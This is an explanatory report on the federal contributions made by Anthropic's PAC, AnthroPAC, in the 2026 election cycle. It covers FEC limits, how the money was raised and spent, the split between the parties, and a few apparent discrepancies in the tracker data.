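# AnthroPAC's contributions to federal candidates and parties in the 2026 election cycle

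## What AnthroPAC is, what it said it would do, and the rules on its giving

AnthroPAC, the political action committee of the AI company Anthropic, gave $198,250 to 81 federal candidates in the 2026 election cycle, with $104,000 going to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats. It also gave $15,000 to each of the four party committees that fund House and Senate campaigns, two Republican and two Democratic.

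A political action committee (PAC) raises money to spend on elections and must register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that collects and publishes federal campaign finance reports. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, registered AnthroPAC on April 3, 2026, seven months before that year's congressional elections. Federal law bars a company from giving its own money to candidates for Congress, but a company may sponsor a PAC that collects voluntary contributions from its staff and gives that money to candidates. The law tightly limits how much such a PAC may accept and give. A super PAC may accept unlimited sums, including from companies, but may not give to candidates.

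The figures above come from *AnthroPAC* (2026), a page of the election tracker run by Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, software pulls new filings from the FEC every six hours and replaces old versions when a committee amends a report. The candidate total is as of December 1, 2026, and the party totals are sums over the tracker's list of recipients. Two entries on the page are hard to reconcile with the legal limits, which need to be explained first.

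### The registration and the reported aims

AnthroPAC registered with the FEC by filing Form 1, the statement of organization, dated April 3, 2026. Its committee number is C00946111, and its treasurer is Allison Rossi. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* called Rossi "the treasurer of Anthropic". That may be a mistake, since the committee's treasurer signs Form 1, and that post is separate from treasurer of the company.

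Form 1 has fields for a committee's name and address, its type, any sponsoring organization, its treasurer, the keeper of its records and its bank. Information about which candidates AnthroPAC means to support, how it intends to balance its giving between the parties and who will choose the recipients comes from press reports, because the form has no fields for it.

The Hill's *Anthropic launches new corporate PAC to ramp up election spending* (2026) gave the most detailed account of the committee's governance that day. Without naming a source, it says its reporter had "learned" that employees alone would fund the PAC, that it would probably give to candidates of both parties, and that a bipartisan board of directors would oversee it. It also mentions a handful of Trump-aligned figures who doubted from the start that the giving would be bipartisan. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up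 PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) also mentions gifts to both parties.

The Washington Examiner is the source for the PAC's focus on AI policy, but it describes that focus in two ways. It first says the PAC is for candidates "involved in artificial intelligence policy", and later says the expected recipients are candidates who "align with Anthropic's interests" in shaping federal AI policy. Bloomberg Government's headline, which refers to "allied lawmakers", is closer to the second description. The difference matters because a senator who writes AI bills that Anthropic opposes would fit the first description but not the second.

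Neither The Hill nor the Washington Examiner quoted anyone at Anthropic. The company filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, and the opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe its governance at some length but do not mention AnthroPAC. The closest thing to a company statement is about a different project. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, reported on a programme aimed at the 2028 presidential race and quoted the hope of reaching "every serious candidate and elected official, in both parties". The quote shows how Anthropic wants its political work to look in general, but it is weak evidence of what anyone intended for the PAC six months earlier.

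These aims were reported, probably from people who knew the plans, so it would be too strong to call them promises. The bipartisan board is the hardest to check. An FEC guide for corporations and unions says that sponsors often adopt bylaws for their PACs, but the law does not require bylaws, and sponsors need not file them unless the FEC requests them. AnthroPAC's routine filings therefore would not show whether its board is balanced, or whether it has one at all.

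The PAC has to disclose who got the money. Its reported aims raise two questions about the recipients, which are whether AnthroPAC gave each party more than a token share and whether the people it funded work on AI policy. Adding up the contributions to each party answers most of the first question. The second requires a standard for what counts as working on AI policy. Bills, committee posts and votes are better evidence than having once given a speech about AI, which would qualify almost anyone in Congress. Working on AI policy is also different from agreeing with Anthropic, though the Washington Examiner's two phrasings conflate them.

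### A second committee with almost the same name

AnthroPAC is easy to confuse with "anthropPAC", a committee whose name has one more "p". John Pike of Washington, DC registered anthropPAC on April 6, three days after Anthropic's registration, under the number C00946376. AnthropPAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026) names Pike as treasurer and founder and has "NONE" in the field for a connected organization, so the committee has no declared tie to Anthropic. On the page for additional text, Pike wrote, "Please don't make the machines that kill us all". Searching by committee number avoids the confusion. Transformer's page is clearly about the company's PAC, since all the top donors on it list Anthropic as their employer.

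### Where the money comes from

A corporate PAC is legally called a "separate segregated fund" because its money is kept in a bank account apart from the company's own. The sponsoring company may ask only certain people to contribute. Under the FEC's *Solicitable class of corporation*, it may at any time ask its executive and administrative staff, its stockholders, and the members of their households. Executive and administrative staff includes salaried employees with managerial, supervisory, policymaking or professional duties, and the FEC lists engineers among its examples of recognized professions. This probably covers a large part of an AI company's workforce, although the FEC warns that no job title qualifies automatically.

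The FEC's *Twice-yearly solicitations of expanded class* allows a company to solicit its remaining employees only twice a year, by letter to their homes. A custodian collects the gifts and does not tell the company who gave nothing or only small sums. Employees cannot use payroll deduction to respond to these appeals. The company may never solicit the general public. The PAC may keep a lawful gift that a stranger sends unasked, but under the FEC's *Who may be solicited for an SSF contribution*, it may not tell outsiders that such gifts are welcome, since that counts as soliciting. The Hill described a PAC that only employees would fund, but the law would also let stockholders and family members contribute.

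Every gift to AnthroPAC must be voluntary, and no person may give more than $5,000 in a calendar year. The FEC's *Limits on contributions received by the SSF* lists the same cap however long a PAC has existed. Spouses have separate caps, even if only one of them has an income, so a couple could give $10,000 a year. Because AnthroPAC did not exist in 2025, $5,000 was also the most any one person could give it during the two-year cycle.

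Many of AnthroPAC's donors gave the $5,000 maximum. Transformer's *Anthropic*, the tracker's page on the company's employees, shows about fifty who did, among them the co-founders Jack Clark and Samuel McCandlish. Others had each made five payments totalling $2,080, an average of $416. Twelve payments of that size come to $4,992, so these donors may well have set up a monthly deduction to stay just below the cap.

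One person can give AnthroPAC up to $5,000 a year, as The Hill and Bloomberg Government reported. The Washington Examiner wrongly described employees as giving "up to $5,000 per candidate for the 2026 election cycle". Employees give to the PAC, not to any particular candidate, and the PAC's own contributions to candidates have a separate limit, which was $3,500 per election for its first six months. The mistake is easy to make because $5,000 appears in several of the rules.

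Anthropic may pay for everything except the political contributions, which come from employees' money. The FEC's *Fundraising for a separate segregated fund (SSF)* permits a sponsor to cover the costs of setting up the PAC, running it and asking for contributions, with no dollar limit, and the sponsor does not report these payments to the FEC. The public record can therefore show what employees gave and where it went, but not what the company spent on the operation. If the PAC pays such bills out of its own account, it must report them as operating expenses, and the company has 30 days to reimburse it. The sponsor may also control the PAC, including its choice of recipients.

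### What the committee may give

How much a PAC may give depends on whether it has become a "multicandidate committee". The FEC's *Limits on contributions made to candidates by the SSF* sets out these limits for 2025 and 2026:

| Recipient | PAC without multicandidate status | PAC with multicandidate status |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | $3,500 per election | $5,000 per election |
| Another PAC | $5,000 per year | $5,000 per year |
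| National party committee | $44,300 per year | $15,000 per year |
| State, district and local party committees, combined | $10,000 per year | $5,000 per year |

The limits apply separately to primary and general elections, so a PAC without multicandidate status can give a total of $7,000 to a candidate who runs in both, and a PAC with it can give $10,000. A PAC can't use the general-election limit for a candidate who loses the primary, but it can for one who is unopposed and therefore certain to win. Contributions to leadership PACs, which politicians run mainly to help their allies, fall under the limit on giving to other PACs. The Republican House and Senate committees (the NRCC and NRSC) and their Democratic counterparts (the DCCC and DSCC) each have a separate limit as national party committees.

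Multicandidate status raises the limit on a PAC's giving to a candidate by $1,500 per election but lowers the limit on its giving to a national party committee by $29,300 a year. The reduction in the party limit has grown over time because only the limits for PACs without the status rise with inflation. The U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections* sets base amounts for those PACs of $2,000 to a candidate and $25,000 to a national party, while the multicandidate limits remain at $5,000 and $15,000.

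To qualify, a PAC must have received contributions from more than 50 people, given to at least five federal candidates, and been registered with the FEC for six months. AnthroPAC far exceeded the minimums for donors and candidates, but the six months, counted from April 3, did not end until October 3, a month before the general election on November 3.

AnthroPAC could not avoid the wait. *Starting a New PAC?* (2013), a newsletter article by the law firm Wiley, covers a case in which a group called Special Operations Speaks PAC asked the FEC about its status. The article's subtitle, "No Shortcuts", gives the outcome. The FEC's *Qualifying as a multicandidate committee (SSF)* includes one exception, for a corporate PAC with an affiliated PAC that already qualifies, but this could not help AnthroPAC because, as The Hill noted, it was Anthropic's first employee-funded PAC.

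The higher candidate limit applies as soon as a committee passes all three tests. The committee must then file a notice, Form 1M, within ten days. If AnthroPAC qualified on October 3, its notice was due by October 13. The FEC's *Multicandidate status* shows that the form includes the dates on which a committee registered, received its 51st contribution and met the requirements. The committee must also mark its status on later reports and tell each candidate about it in writing when it contributes.

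These limits explain some of the pattern in AnthroPAC's giving. Twenty-five candidates received $3,500, the most that a PAC without multicandidate status may give a candidate for a single election. The party gifts are harder to explain, because AnthroPAC gave each of four committees $15,000, the multicandidate limit, before it could have qualified for that status and while its limit for each was still $44,300. It paid the NRCC on June 29, the DSCC and NRSC on August 6, and the DCCC on September 25. The filings do not record a motive, but its managers may have been planning for the rules that would apply from October or simply following the practice of established corporate PACs.

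The tracker's figures for two recipients need checking against the filings. Senator James Risch, an Idaho Republican, is listed as receiving $7,500, which is $500 more than a PAC without multicandidate status may give one candidate across a primary and a general election. Transformer's list of gifts to candidates has no dates, so part of that sum may have come after October 3, under the higher limit. Fongress PAC is listed as receiving $3,500 on August 25 and another $3,500 on September 18. The $7,000 total exceeds the limit on gifts to another PAC, which is $5,000 a year with or without multicandidate status. A duplicated record, a later refund or an error in how the tracker categorized the recipient would explain the excess. Otherwise, AnthroPAC gave $2,000 too much.

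## What AnthroPAC's filings show about money raised and spent

AnthroPAC started with an empty account and, according to Transformer, raised $403,937 and spent $321,669 between April 3 and October 14, 2026. Nearly all of the spending, which equaled about 80 percent of the money raised, was on gifts to candidates, party committees and other PACs. The remaining $82,268, held nearly three weeks before the election, was enough for sixteen more gifts of $5,000, the most AnthroPAC could give a candidate per election once it became a multicandidate committee. These totals don't include any gifts made after October 14.

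### What each report covers

PACs report their finances to the FEC on Form 3X. Each report starts the day after the previous one ended, and a new committee's first report must also include anything it did before registering. The FEC's calendar gives these dates for a PAC that files quarterly:

| Report | Last day covered | Due |
|---|---|---|
| July quarterly | June 30, 2026 | July 15, 2026 |
| October quarterly | September 30, 2026 | October 15, 2026 |
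| Pre-general | October 14, 2026 | October 22, 2026 |
| Post-general | November 23, 2026 | December 3, 2026 |
| Year-end | December 31, 2026 | January 31, 2027 |

Some PACs file monthly instead. Their pre-general and post-general reports replace the usual November and December reports, according to the FEC's *General election report notice for monthly filing PACs and parties (2026)*. Both kinds of filer therefore have the same deadlines from October onward.

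AnthroPAC's totals end on October 14, the last day of the pre-general period, so it almost certainly filed a pre-general report. Monthly filers must file one. Quarterly filers must do so only if they spent money on the general election between October 1 and 14 or had earlier general-election spending that they had not yet disclosed, according to the FEC's *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)*. If AnthroPAC files quarterly, it was probably still giving to candidates in October, because its last dated gift to another committee was on September 30.

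Every PAC must file the post-general report, even if it had no activity in the period, according to the FEC's *Pre- and Post-General Reports (2026)*. The deadline fell two days after Transformer's December 1 update, so the totals leave out whatever AnthroPAC raised and gave from October 15 to November 23, including the last 20 days of the campaign. AnthroPAC began that period with $82,268, enough to increase its total giving by a quarter without raising more money. If it had qualified on October 3, it also had a higher limit on gifts to candidates.

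The year-end report will complete the cycle's filings. It is due January 31, 2027, a Sunday, and the FEC does not extend deadlines that fall on a weekend.

### Who gave the money

A mid-October version of Transformer's page on Anthropic employees lists 384 gifts to AnthroPAC from about 150 people, worth $360,074 in total. An exact count of donors is difficult because the page lists some of them twice under different job titles.

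Fifty-one donors had given the legal maximum of $5,000, all but one of them in a single payment. Their $255,000 made up 71 percent of the listed sum. Thirty-nine of the 51 have the title "member of technical staff", which Anthropic uses for engineers and researchers. Unlike Clark and McCandlish, a third co-founder, Jared Kaplan, gave in instalments, totalling $2,080.

The company's policy staff gave much less. Twenty-one donors with "public policy" in their job titles gave a total of about $29,800, or 8 percent. Marina Favaro, a public policy manager, gave $5,000, and three other policy managers, Anthony Cimino, Brian Peters and Cesar Fernandez, each gave $2,080. AnthroPAC therefore depends financially on technical employees, but this explains little about its choice of candidates, because donors to a corporate PAC let the PAC choose the recipients. Many of these donors also gave directly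 to candidates they picked themselves.

Twenty-four donors had reached $2,080 in instalments, probably by giving $208 from each of their two paychecks a month, with AnthroPAC reporting each month's pair as one payment. Several smaller totals, such as $1,872, $1,664, $1,248 and $832, are also multiples of $208, and there are two single gifts of exactly $208. Ten such deductions up to the end of September would have begun in early May, about a month after AnthroPAC registered. Among employees who chose smaller amounts, eighteen had made three payments averaging $100, and seven had made four averaging $200.

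The 51 donors who had given the maximum could not give again in 2026, so any further income that year had to come from instalments and new donors. The limits for those 51 reset in January 2027, when they could together give another $255,000.

The listed gifts total $43,863 less than the $403,937 that AnthroPAC raised. Small gifts probably explain part of the difference, since a committee must name a donor only once that person's contributions reach a $200 threshold. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because even at just under $200 each, that would take about 220 unnamed donors, more than the number of named donors. AnthroPAC also seems to name some donors when it doesn't have to, since the list includes several people below the threshold, three of them with single gifts of $50.

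Timing could explain more of the shortfall. If the mid-October list stopped at September 30, it would miss two weeks of gifts, and nine new donors giving the maximum in that time could account for the difference. Transformer also sorts donors by employer, so its Anthropic page would miss a contribution from a stockholder or an employee's spouse who works elsewhere. AnthroPAC's Form 3X would resolve part of this, because it reports itemized and unitemized contributions separately.

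### Why the gifts add up to more than the spending

Transformer lists $198,250 in contributions to candidates and $123,500 in payments to other committees. These total $321,750, $81 more than AnthroPAC's reported spending.

The gap is small, but it should not exist. *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed by The Counter, an unrelated committee in Montana, shows the layout of Form 3X. Total disbursements are the sum of gifts to candidates and committees, operating costs, refunds to donors and several other kinds of payment, so gifts cannot exceed the total unless the committee has entered a negative amount somewhere.

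Rounding cannot explain the difference either. Every gift on Transformer's two lists is a multiple of $250, but the spending total of $321,669 is not. If those amounts are right, AnthroPAC must have had some other spending, and the lists must include at least $250 that is missing from the total, so the true overcount is larger than $81.

The two entries that looked doubtful under the contribution limits are the obvious ones to check. Fongress PAC appears twice at $3,500, and Senator James Risch's $7,500 is $500 more than AnthroPAC could have given before October 3. The table shows AnthroPAC's other spending under each possible correction.

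| Correction to the lists | Gifts remaining | Other spending implied |
|---|---|---|
| None | $321,750 | −$81 |
| Reduce Risch's total to $7,000 | $321,250 | $419 |
| Remove one Fongress entry | $318,250 | $3,419 |
| Make both changes | $317,750 | $3,919 |

Each of the three corrections gives a plausible result. Anthropic may pay its PAC's overheads, in which case the PAC itself might pay out only a few hundred or a few thousand dollars in bank fees, card-processing charges and donor refunds.

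The Fongress entry is the more likely source of the discrepancy. Its two payments are dated August 25 and September 18, so a simple copying error seems less likely than a lost or uncashed cheque. If AnthroPAC voided the August cheque and sent a new one in September, it would normally record the first as a negative payment. The spending total would then count the gift once, while a tracker that listed only positive payments would show it twice. This would also explain the apparent breach of the $5,000 limit on gifts to another PAC. This explanation is a guess until someone checks AnthroPAC's itemized entries.

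A refund from Fongress PAC could correct an excessive contribution, but it could not make AnthroPAC's total spending smaller than the sum of its contributions. On Form 3X, a committee reports a returned contribution as money received, on a separate line, and leaves the original payment in its spending total.

Another explanation is possible because the candidate total on Transformer's page is as of December 1, while the spending total stops at October 14. AnthroPAC could have filed its post-general report early, at any time after November 23, and some later gifts could have appeared in the candidate list before the page's other figures changed. In that case, both Fongress payments might be genuine. But one would expect the cash and spending totals to change at the same time, and they had not.

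The largest of these corrections would reduce the total of AnthroPAC's listed gifts by $4,000, or a little over 1 percent. Only the correction to Risch's figure would affect the candidate total.

### When AnthroPAC gave

AnthroPAC made its payments to other committees on seven days:

| Date in 2026 | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| June 29 | 6 | $37,500 |
| July 7 | 1 | $4,000 |
| August 6 | 4 | $37,000 |
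| August 25 | 3 | $10,500 |
| September 18 | 1 | $3,500 |
| September 25 | 5 | $29,500 |
| September 30 | 1 | $1,500 |

AnthroPAC gave more than half of this money, $68,500, in the last week of a quarter. Campaigns and party committees usually press donors hardest just before the quarter ends, because a strong quarterly report helps them raise more.

Transformer gives no dates for the gifts to candidates, which make up more than three-fifths of the money on its lists. The 25 candidates who received exactly $3,500 probably got it before October 3, when that was still the limit for one election, and no candidate on the list received exactly $5,000. Four candidates, including Risch, have links to two filings. The tracker replaces old versions of a report when a committee amends it, so two links probably mean that AnthroPAC gave to the same candidate in two reporting periods. Exact dates would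 have to come from AnthroPAC's itemized reports or from those of the 81 campaigns.

AnthroPAC made its earliest dated gifts, six payments to other committees, on June 29, during a serious dispute between Anthropic and the federal government. The largest was $15,000 to the NRCC, the Republicans' House campaign committee. On June 12 the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

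Those payments have more ordinary explanations than an attempt to win help from the president's party. AnthroPAC registered ten weeks before the order, and press reports on the day it registered said it would give to both parties. If payroll deductions began in May, a new PAC would have had money to spend by about late June, and June 29 was the day before the quarter closed. Four of the six payments, totaling $20,000, went to groups that support Democrats, who had little influence over a Republican administration's Commerce Department.

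The return of the models is no better as evidence of the effect of political giving. A video caption accompanying Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) attributes the lifting of the controls to safeguards Anthropic had added to the models. A caption is weak support for a claim about a government decision, but it does offer a cause other than political giving.

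Anthropic also argued its case more directly, spending nearly $2 million on lobbying between April and June, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That was about six times what AnthroPAC spent in its first six months. The lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, and export controls were among the subjects. But the spending figure covers the whole quarter, so it does not show how much of the lobbying came after June 12.

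The dates of AnthroPAC's contributions do not establish why it made them. A contribution before July 1 could have been a request for help, one soon after could have been thanks, and one in September could have been meant to guard against another order. AnthroPAC gave about $86,000 of the $123,500 after the models had returned, which is consistent with both cynical and charitable explanations. It also has no contributions from earlier years to compare with, so it is impossible to tell whether the order changed its plans. A budget or list of intended recipients from before June 12 would be much better evidence, but the FEC does not require PACs to file either.

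## Which candidates and party committees got the money, and how it split by party

AnthroPAC gave 52.5 percent of its candidate contributions to Republicans and 47.5 percent to Democrats. Including its gifts to party committees and other PACs narrows the gap. The names of a few of those PACs don't show which party they favor, but neither party got less than about 45 percent of the total, regardless of how those PACs lean.

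Almost all of AnthroPAC's candidate money went to lawmakers. At least 80 of the 81 recipients were already in Congress, including 18 senators whose seats were not up for election in 2026.

### The 81 candidates

This table rearranges Transformer's list by party and amount, with senators in italics.

| Amount each | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | *James Risch* | None |
| $3,500 | Troy Balderson, Gus Bilirakis, Tom Emmer, Brett Guthrie, Bill Huizenga, *Bernie Moreno*, Jay Obernolte, Guy Reschenthaler, *Tim Sheehy*, Rob Wittman | Pete Aguilar, *Richard Blumenthal*, *Lisa Blunt Rochester*, *Maria Cantwell*, Katherine Clark, *Martin Heinrich*, *Mark Kelly*, Ted Lieu, *Ben Ray Luján*, *Patty Murray*, *Alex Padilla*, *Jack Reed*, *Brian Schatz*, *Adam Schiff*, *Chuck Schumer* |
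| $2,500 | *Jim Banks*, Tom Barrett, *Ted Budd*, *Tom Cotton*, Scott Franklin, Russell Fry, Pat Harrigan, Richard Hudson, *Jon Husted*, Brian Mast, Nathaniel Moran, Zach Nunn, Bob Onder, August Pfluger, Mike Rogers, *Rick Scott* | Troy Carter, *Chris Coons*, Gregory Meeks, Frank Pallone, *Mark Warner*, *Raphael Warnock* |
| $2,000 | *Bill Hagerty*, *Dave McCormick*, *Ashley Moody*, *Pete Ricketts* | Jim Himes, Sam Liccardo, Zoe Lofgren, Kevin Mullin, Adam Smith |
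| $1,500 | Michael Baumgartner, Darin LaHood, *Mike Rounds* | Ami Bera, Vicente Gonzalez, Marcy Kaptur, Kristen McDonald Rivet, Robert Menendez, Jimmy Panetta, Derek Tran |
| $1,250 | None | Herb Conaway, Henry Cuellar, Don Davis, Raul Ruiz, Gabe Vasquez |
| $1,000 | *Kevin Cramer*, Rick Crawford, Lance Gooden, Kevin Hern, Erin Houchin, Brad Knott, Julia Letlow, Lisa McClain, Rudy Yakym | None |
| **Total** | **43 candidates, $104,000** | **38 candidates, $94,250** |

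Robert Menendez is the New Jersey congressman, not his father, the former senator of the same name.

Republicans got more money mainly because five more Republicans than Democrats received gifts. The median gift was $2,500 for both parties, and the average was slightly higher for Democrats, at $2,480 compared with $2,419. Democrats received 15 of the 25 gifts of $3,500.

All nine $1,000 gifts went to Republicans, and all five $1,250 gifts went to Democrats. AnthroPAC may have drawn up a separate list or budget for each party, but writing the cheques in a few batches for different fundraising events could have produced much the same pattern.

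Republicans held a little over half the seats in Congress, so a PAC that picked members at random would have split its money in roughly the same way. *Who funds your member of Congress?*, from contributions.fyi, reports a similar split for PAC money from communications and technology organizations, with 53 percent going to Republicans.

### The $3,500 ceiling and the Risch entry

The gifts cluster at $3,500 because that was AnthroPAC's limit per election until October at the earliest. Primary and general elections have separate limits, so it could have given some candidates twice as much, but many states had held their primaries before its first dated payments to other committees, on June 29. If it began giving to candidates around then, it could use only the general-election limit for many of them.

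AnthroPAC seems to have kept track of the $3,500 limit. The four candidates who probably received money in two reporting periods are all Republicans. Three of them, Emmer, Huizenga and Wittman, received exactly $3,500 in total, which is consistent with AnthroPAC giving a smaller amount first and then adding enough to reach the limit.

The fourth is Risch, the Idaho senator, who received $7,500. He chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and was running for re-election, so AnthroPAC's support isn't surprising. But the amount is more than twice what anyone else got, and it is hard to reconcile with the rules. Idaho held its primary on May 19. A gift made after a primary normally counts toward the general election, unless the donor designates it for the primary and the campaign still has primary debts.

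Even with multicandidate status, AnthroPAC could give Risch only $5,000 for the general election. For the whole $7,500 to be lawful, at least $2,500 must have counted toward another election, most likely the primary. AnthroPAC could have lawfully given $2,500 in the spring and $5,000 in October, which would be the only sign in the candidate list that it used its higher limit. A spring gift would also make Risch one of the first people it funded, since AnthroPAC was less than seven weeks old when Idaho held its primary.

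AnthroPAC may instead have given $2,500 in the summer and $5,000 in October, both for the general election, which would be $2,500 over the limit. Campaigns that receive too much can refund the excess or, with the donor's written agreement, assign it to a different election. The tracker could also have counted a gift twice after an amended filing. Transformer takes committees' payments from Schedule B, the part of an FEC report that itemizes them. Each entry lists the date and the election, so the entries for the gifts to Risch would show which explanation is right.

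The party split would change little if Risch had received $3,500. The Republican total would be exactly $100,000, and the Republican share of candidate money would be 51.5 percent.

### Incumbents, leaders and committee chairs

Mike Rogers is the only name on the list that could belong to someone outside Congress, because two Republicans with that name were running for office in 2026. One is an Alabama congressman who chairs the House Armed Services Committee. The other is a former Michigan congressman who was running for that state's open Senate seat. Transformer doesn't give the candidates' states or offices, so its list doesn't show which Rogers is meant.

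The Alabama congressman is much the likelier recipient. AnthroPAC gave to no other candidate from outside Congress, and it also funded Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on Armed Services. It made the same kind of pairing on several other committees, giving to both the Republican chair and the senior Democrat:

| Committee | Republican chair | Senior Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Guthrie, $3,500 | Pallone, $2,500 |
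| House Foreign Affairs | Mast, $2,500 | Meeks, $2,500 |
| House Intelligence | Crawford, $1,000 | Himes, $2,000 |
| Senate Intelligence | Cotton, $2,500 | Warner, $2,500 |
| House Armed Services | Rogers, $2,500, if he is the Alabama congressman | Smith, $2,000 |

The committee number on AnthroPAC's payment would confirm which Rogers received it. Both men are Republicans, so the party totals are the same either way.

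Julia Letlow, a Louisiana congresswoman, entered the race for fellow Republican Senator Bill Cassidy's seat in January 2026 with President Trump's endorsement, so AnthroPAC's $1,000 contribution to her probably went to a Senate campaign. The contribution would be unusual for this list only if AnthroPAC made it before the party chose its nominee, because it would then have supported a challenger to a sitting senator.

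AnthroPAC also gave to many party leaders, though not to the most senior ones in the House. It gave $3,500 each to Emmer and Clark, the Republican and Democratic whips, who round up votes for their parties, and to Reschenthaler, Emmer's chief deputy. The only other House Democrats who got $3,500 were Aguilar and Lieu, the chair and vice chair of the Democratic caucus. Hudson, who ran the House Republicans' campaign committee, got $2,500, and McClain, who chaired the House Republican conference, got $1,000.

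AnthroPAC's recipients do not include Speaker Mike Johnson or Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. In the Senate, it gave to Schumer, the Democratic leader, but not to John Thune, the Republican leader. It's hard to conclude much from these omissions. Johnson and Jeffries are among the four members who took the most PAC money from 2021 to 2026, according to contributions.fyi, so $3,500 from a new PAC might have impressed them less than it would a deputy. AnthroPAC could equally have planned to give to them later.

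Twelve members of Congress from California, Anthropic's home state, received $29,250 in all, about 15 percent of the candidate money. All but Obernolte are Democrats, and those eleven received more than a quarter of what AnthroPAC gave to Democratic candidates. Mullin, Liccardo and Lofgren represent parts of the Bay Area, where the company is based. A company PAC that funds its local members will tilt toward whichever party dominates the area, so some of AnthroPAC's Democratic money probably has more to do with geography than with ideology or AI.

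No one on the list was trying to enter Congress for the first time, again assuming that Rogers is the Alabama congressman. Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California, two state legislators known for writing AI safety laws, ran for the House in 2026, but neither is on the list. Timing may explain Bores's absence, because New York held its primary on June 23, before AnthroPAC's first dated payments, but it doesn't explain why the list has no newcomers from any state.

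### Senators who were not on the ballot

Senators serve six-year terms, and about a third of Senate seats are up for election every two years. Of the 29 sitting senators AnthroPAC funded, 11 held seats that were up in 2026. The other 18, whose seats are next up in 2028 or 2030, received more money in total than those 11.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators on the 2026 ballot | 4, $12,000 | 7, $20,000 | 11, $32,000 |
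| Senators not on the ballot | 11, $37,500 | 7, $17,500 | 18, $55,000 |
| House | 23, $44,750 | 29, $66,500 | 52, $111,250 |
| **Total** | **38, $94,250** | **43, $104,000** | **81, $198,250** |

The House row includes Rogers and Letlow. Husted and Moody count as on the ballot because both were appointed to vacant seats and had to run in special elections.

More than a quarter of AnthroPAC's candidate money went to people whose jobs were not at stake in 2026. The clearest example is in Georgia, where AnthroPAC gave $2,500 to Warnock, whose term runs until January 2029, and nothing to the state's other Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, who was defending one of the most closely fought seats in the country. A donor trying to win a Senate seat for the Democrats would have given to Ossoff instead.

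Political committees often make gifts like these. Legis1, a political data service, reports that In The Arena PAC, which belongs to the Arkansas Republican French Hill, gave $5,000 to each of 36 Republican Senate candidates on June 16. None of the six candidates Legis1 names was up for election before 2028, and two of them, Budd and Rick Scott, also got money from AnthroPAC. Senators between elections still vote and sit on committees, and they have to start raising money long before their next campaign begins.

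The parties got nearly equal amounts overall, but the split differed by chamber. Democrats got 57 percent of the money that went to senators, and Republicans got 60 percent of the money that went to House candidates.

The Senate figure is striking because Republicans had the majority there. Among senators on the ballot in 2026, AnthroPAC funded more Republicans than Democrats because Republicans had more seats to defend. The parties had similar numbers of senators not on the ballot, but AnthroPAC funded 11 of the Democrats and seven of the Republicans, and gave the Democrats more than twice as much. If AnthroPAC had a target for the split between parties, it seems to have applied it to the total and not to each chamber.

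### How recipients in contested races fared

Most of the recipients held safe seats or weren't running. About ten were in competitive races. The Republicans among them were Husted, who faced former senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and Representatives Nunn of Iowa and Barrett of Michigan. Each received $2,500.

The Democrats were Kaptur, Tran, McDonald Rivet, Gonzalez, Cuellar, Vasquez and Davis. AnthroPAC gave them between $1,250 and $1,500 each, the smallest amounts it gave to any Democrat. New maps in Texas, North Carolina and Ohio had made the districts of Cuellar, Gonzalez, Davis and Kaptur more Republican. These seven were the Democrats who most needed money to keep their seats, but they each got less than half as much as senators who were not running.

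Contested races in general went badly for Republicans on November 3. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* measures how much of each group's outside spending, meaning money spent independently of the campaigns, was on the winning side. Its figures use FEC filings through November 13. The results for the main super PACs supporting each party's House and Senate candidates are unusually one-sided:

| Super PAC | Side | Spent in decided races | On the winning side |
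|---|---|---|---|
| WinSenate | Senate Democrats | $281.5 million | 100% |
| HMP (House Majority PAC) | House Democrats | $275.8 million | 91% |
| SLF PAC (Senate Leadership Fund) | Senate Republicans | $345.1 million | 3% |
| CLF (Congressional Leadership Fund) | House Republicans | $221.5 million | 4% |

These groups spend most of their money where they think the result is in doubt. The figures suggest that most of the seven Democrats probably kept their seats and that Husted, Nunn and Barrett probably lost, but they are totals for each group and don't identify the winner of any particular race. A Republican who kept a seat with little outside help would barely affect those totals. The proper test is the certified result for each seat, which would be quick to check for only about ten races.

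Crediting or blaming AnthroPAC for any of these outcomes would be wrong. According to contributions.fyi, the typical House member raised about $6.1 million from 2021 to 2026, so a $1,500 gift would be about 0.025% of that. AnthroPAC also reported no outside spending of its own, as all its listed payments went to campaigns and other committees.

The election matters more for the value of the relationships AnthroPAC was building. Before the vote, polling by The Hill and Emerson College, cited in a Legis1 article on a conservative PAC, had Republicans about eight points behind nationally, but AnthroPAC gave them 60 percent of its House money. That split is more consistent with seeking a hearing from the people then in power, during a dispute with a Republican administration, than with simply betting on the next majority.

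AnthroPAC also gave to Pallone, Meeks, Himes and Smith, all senior Democrats on important House committees, and to Lofgren, a senior Democrat on the Science Committee. A committee's senior minority member usually becomes chair when the majority changes, so these members would probably become chairs if Democrats won the House.

### Party committees and caucus PACs

AnthroPAC made 21 payments worth $123,500 to 20 other committees. Nearly half, $60,000, went to the two parties' congressional campaign committees, with $15,000 each to the Democratic DCCC and DSCC and the Republican NRCC and NRSC. Because the parties compete for the same seats, these equal gifts more or less cancel out as help with winning elections, but they still make AnthroPAC a donor to all four committees.

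Another $30,000 went to PACs attached to groups of lawmakers, at the annual maximum of $5,000 each. Five of these six groups are Democratic:

| PAC | Whom it represents or supports |
|---|---|
| New Democrat Coalition Action Fund | Centrist House Democrats |
| Congressional Black Caucus PAC | Candidates backed by the Congressional Black Caucus |
| CHC BOLD PAC | Candidates backed by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus |
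| ASPIRE PAC | Asian American and Pacific Islander Democrats |
| Elect Democratic Women | Democratic women running for the House |
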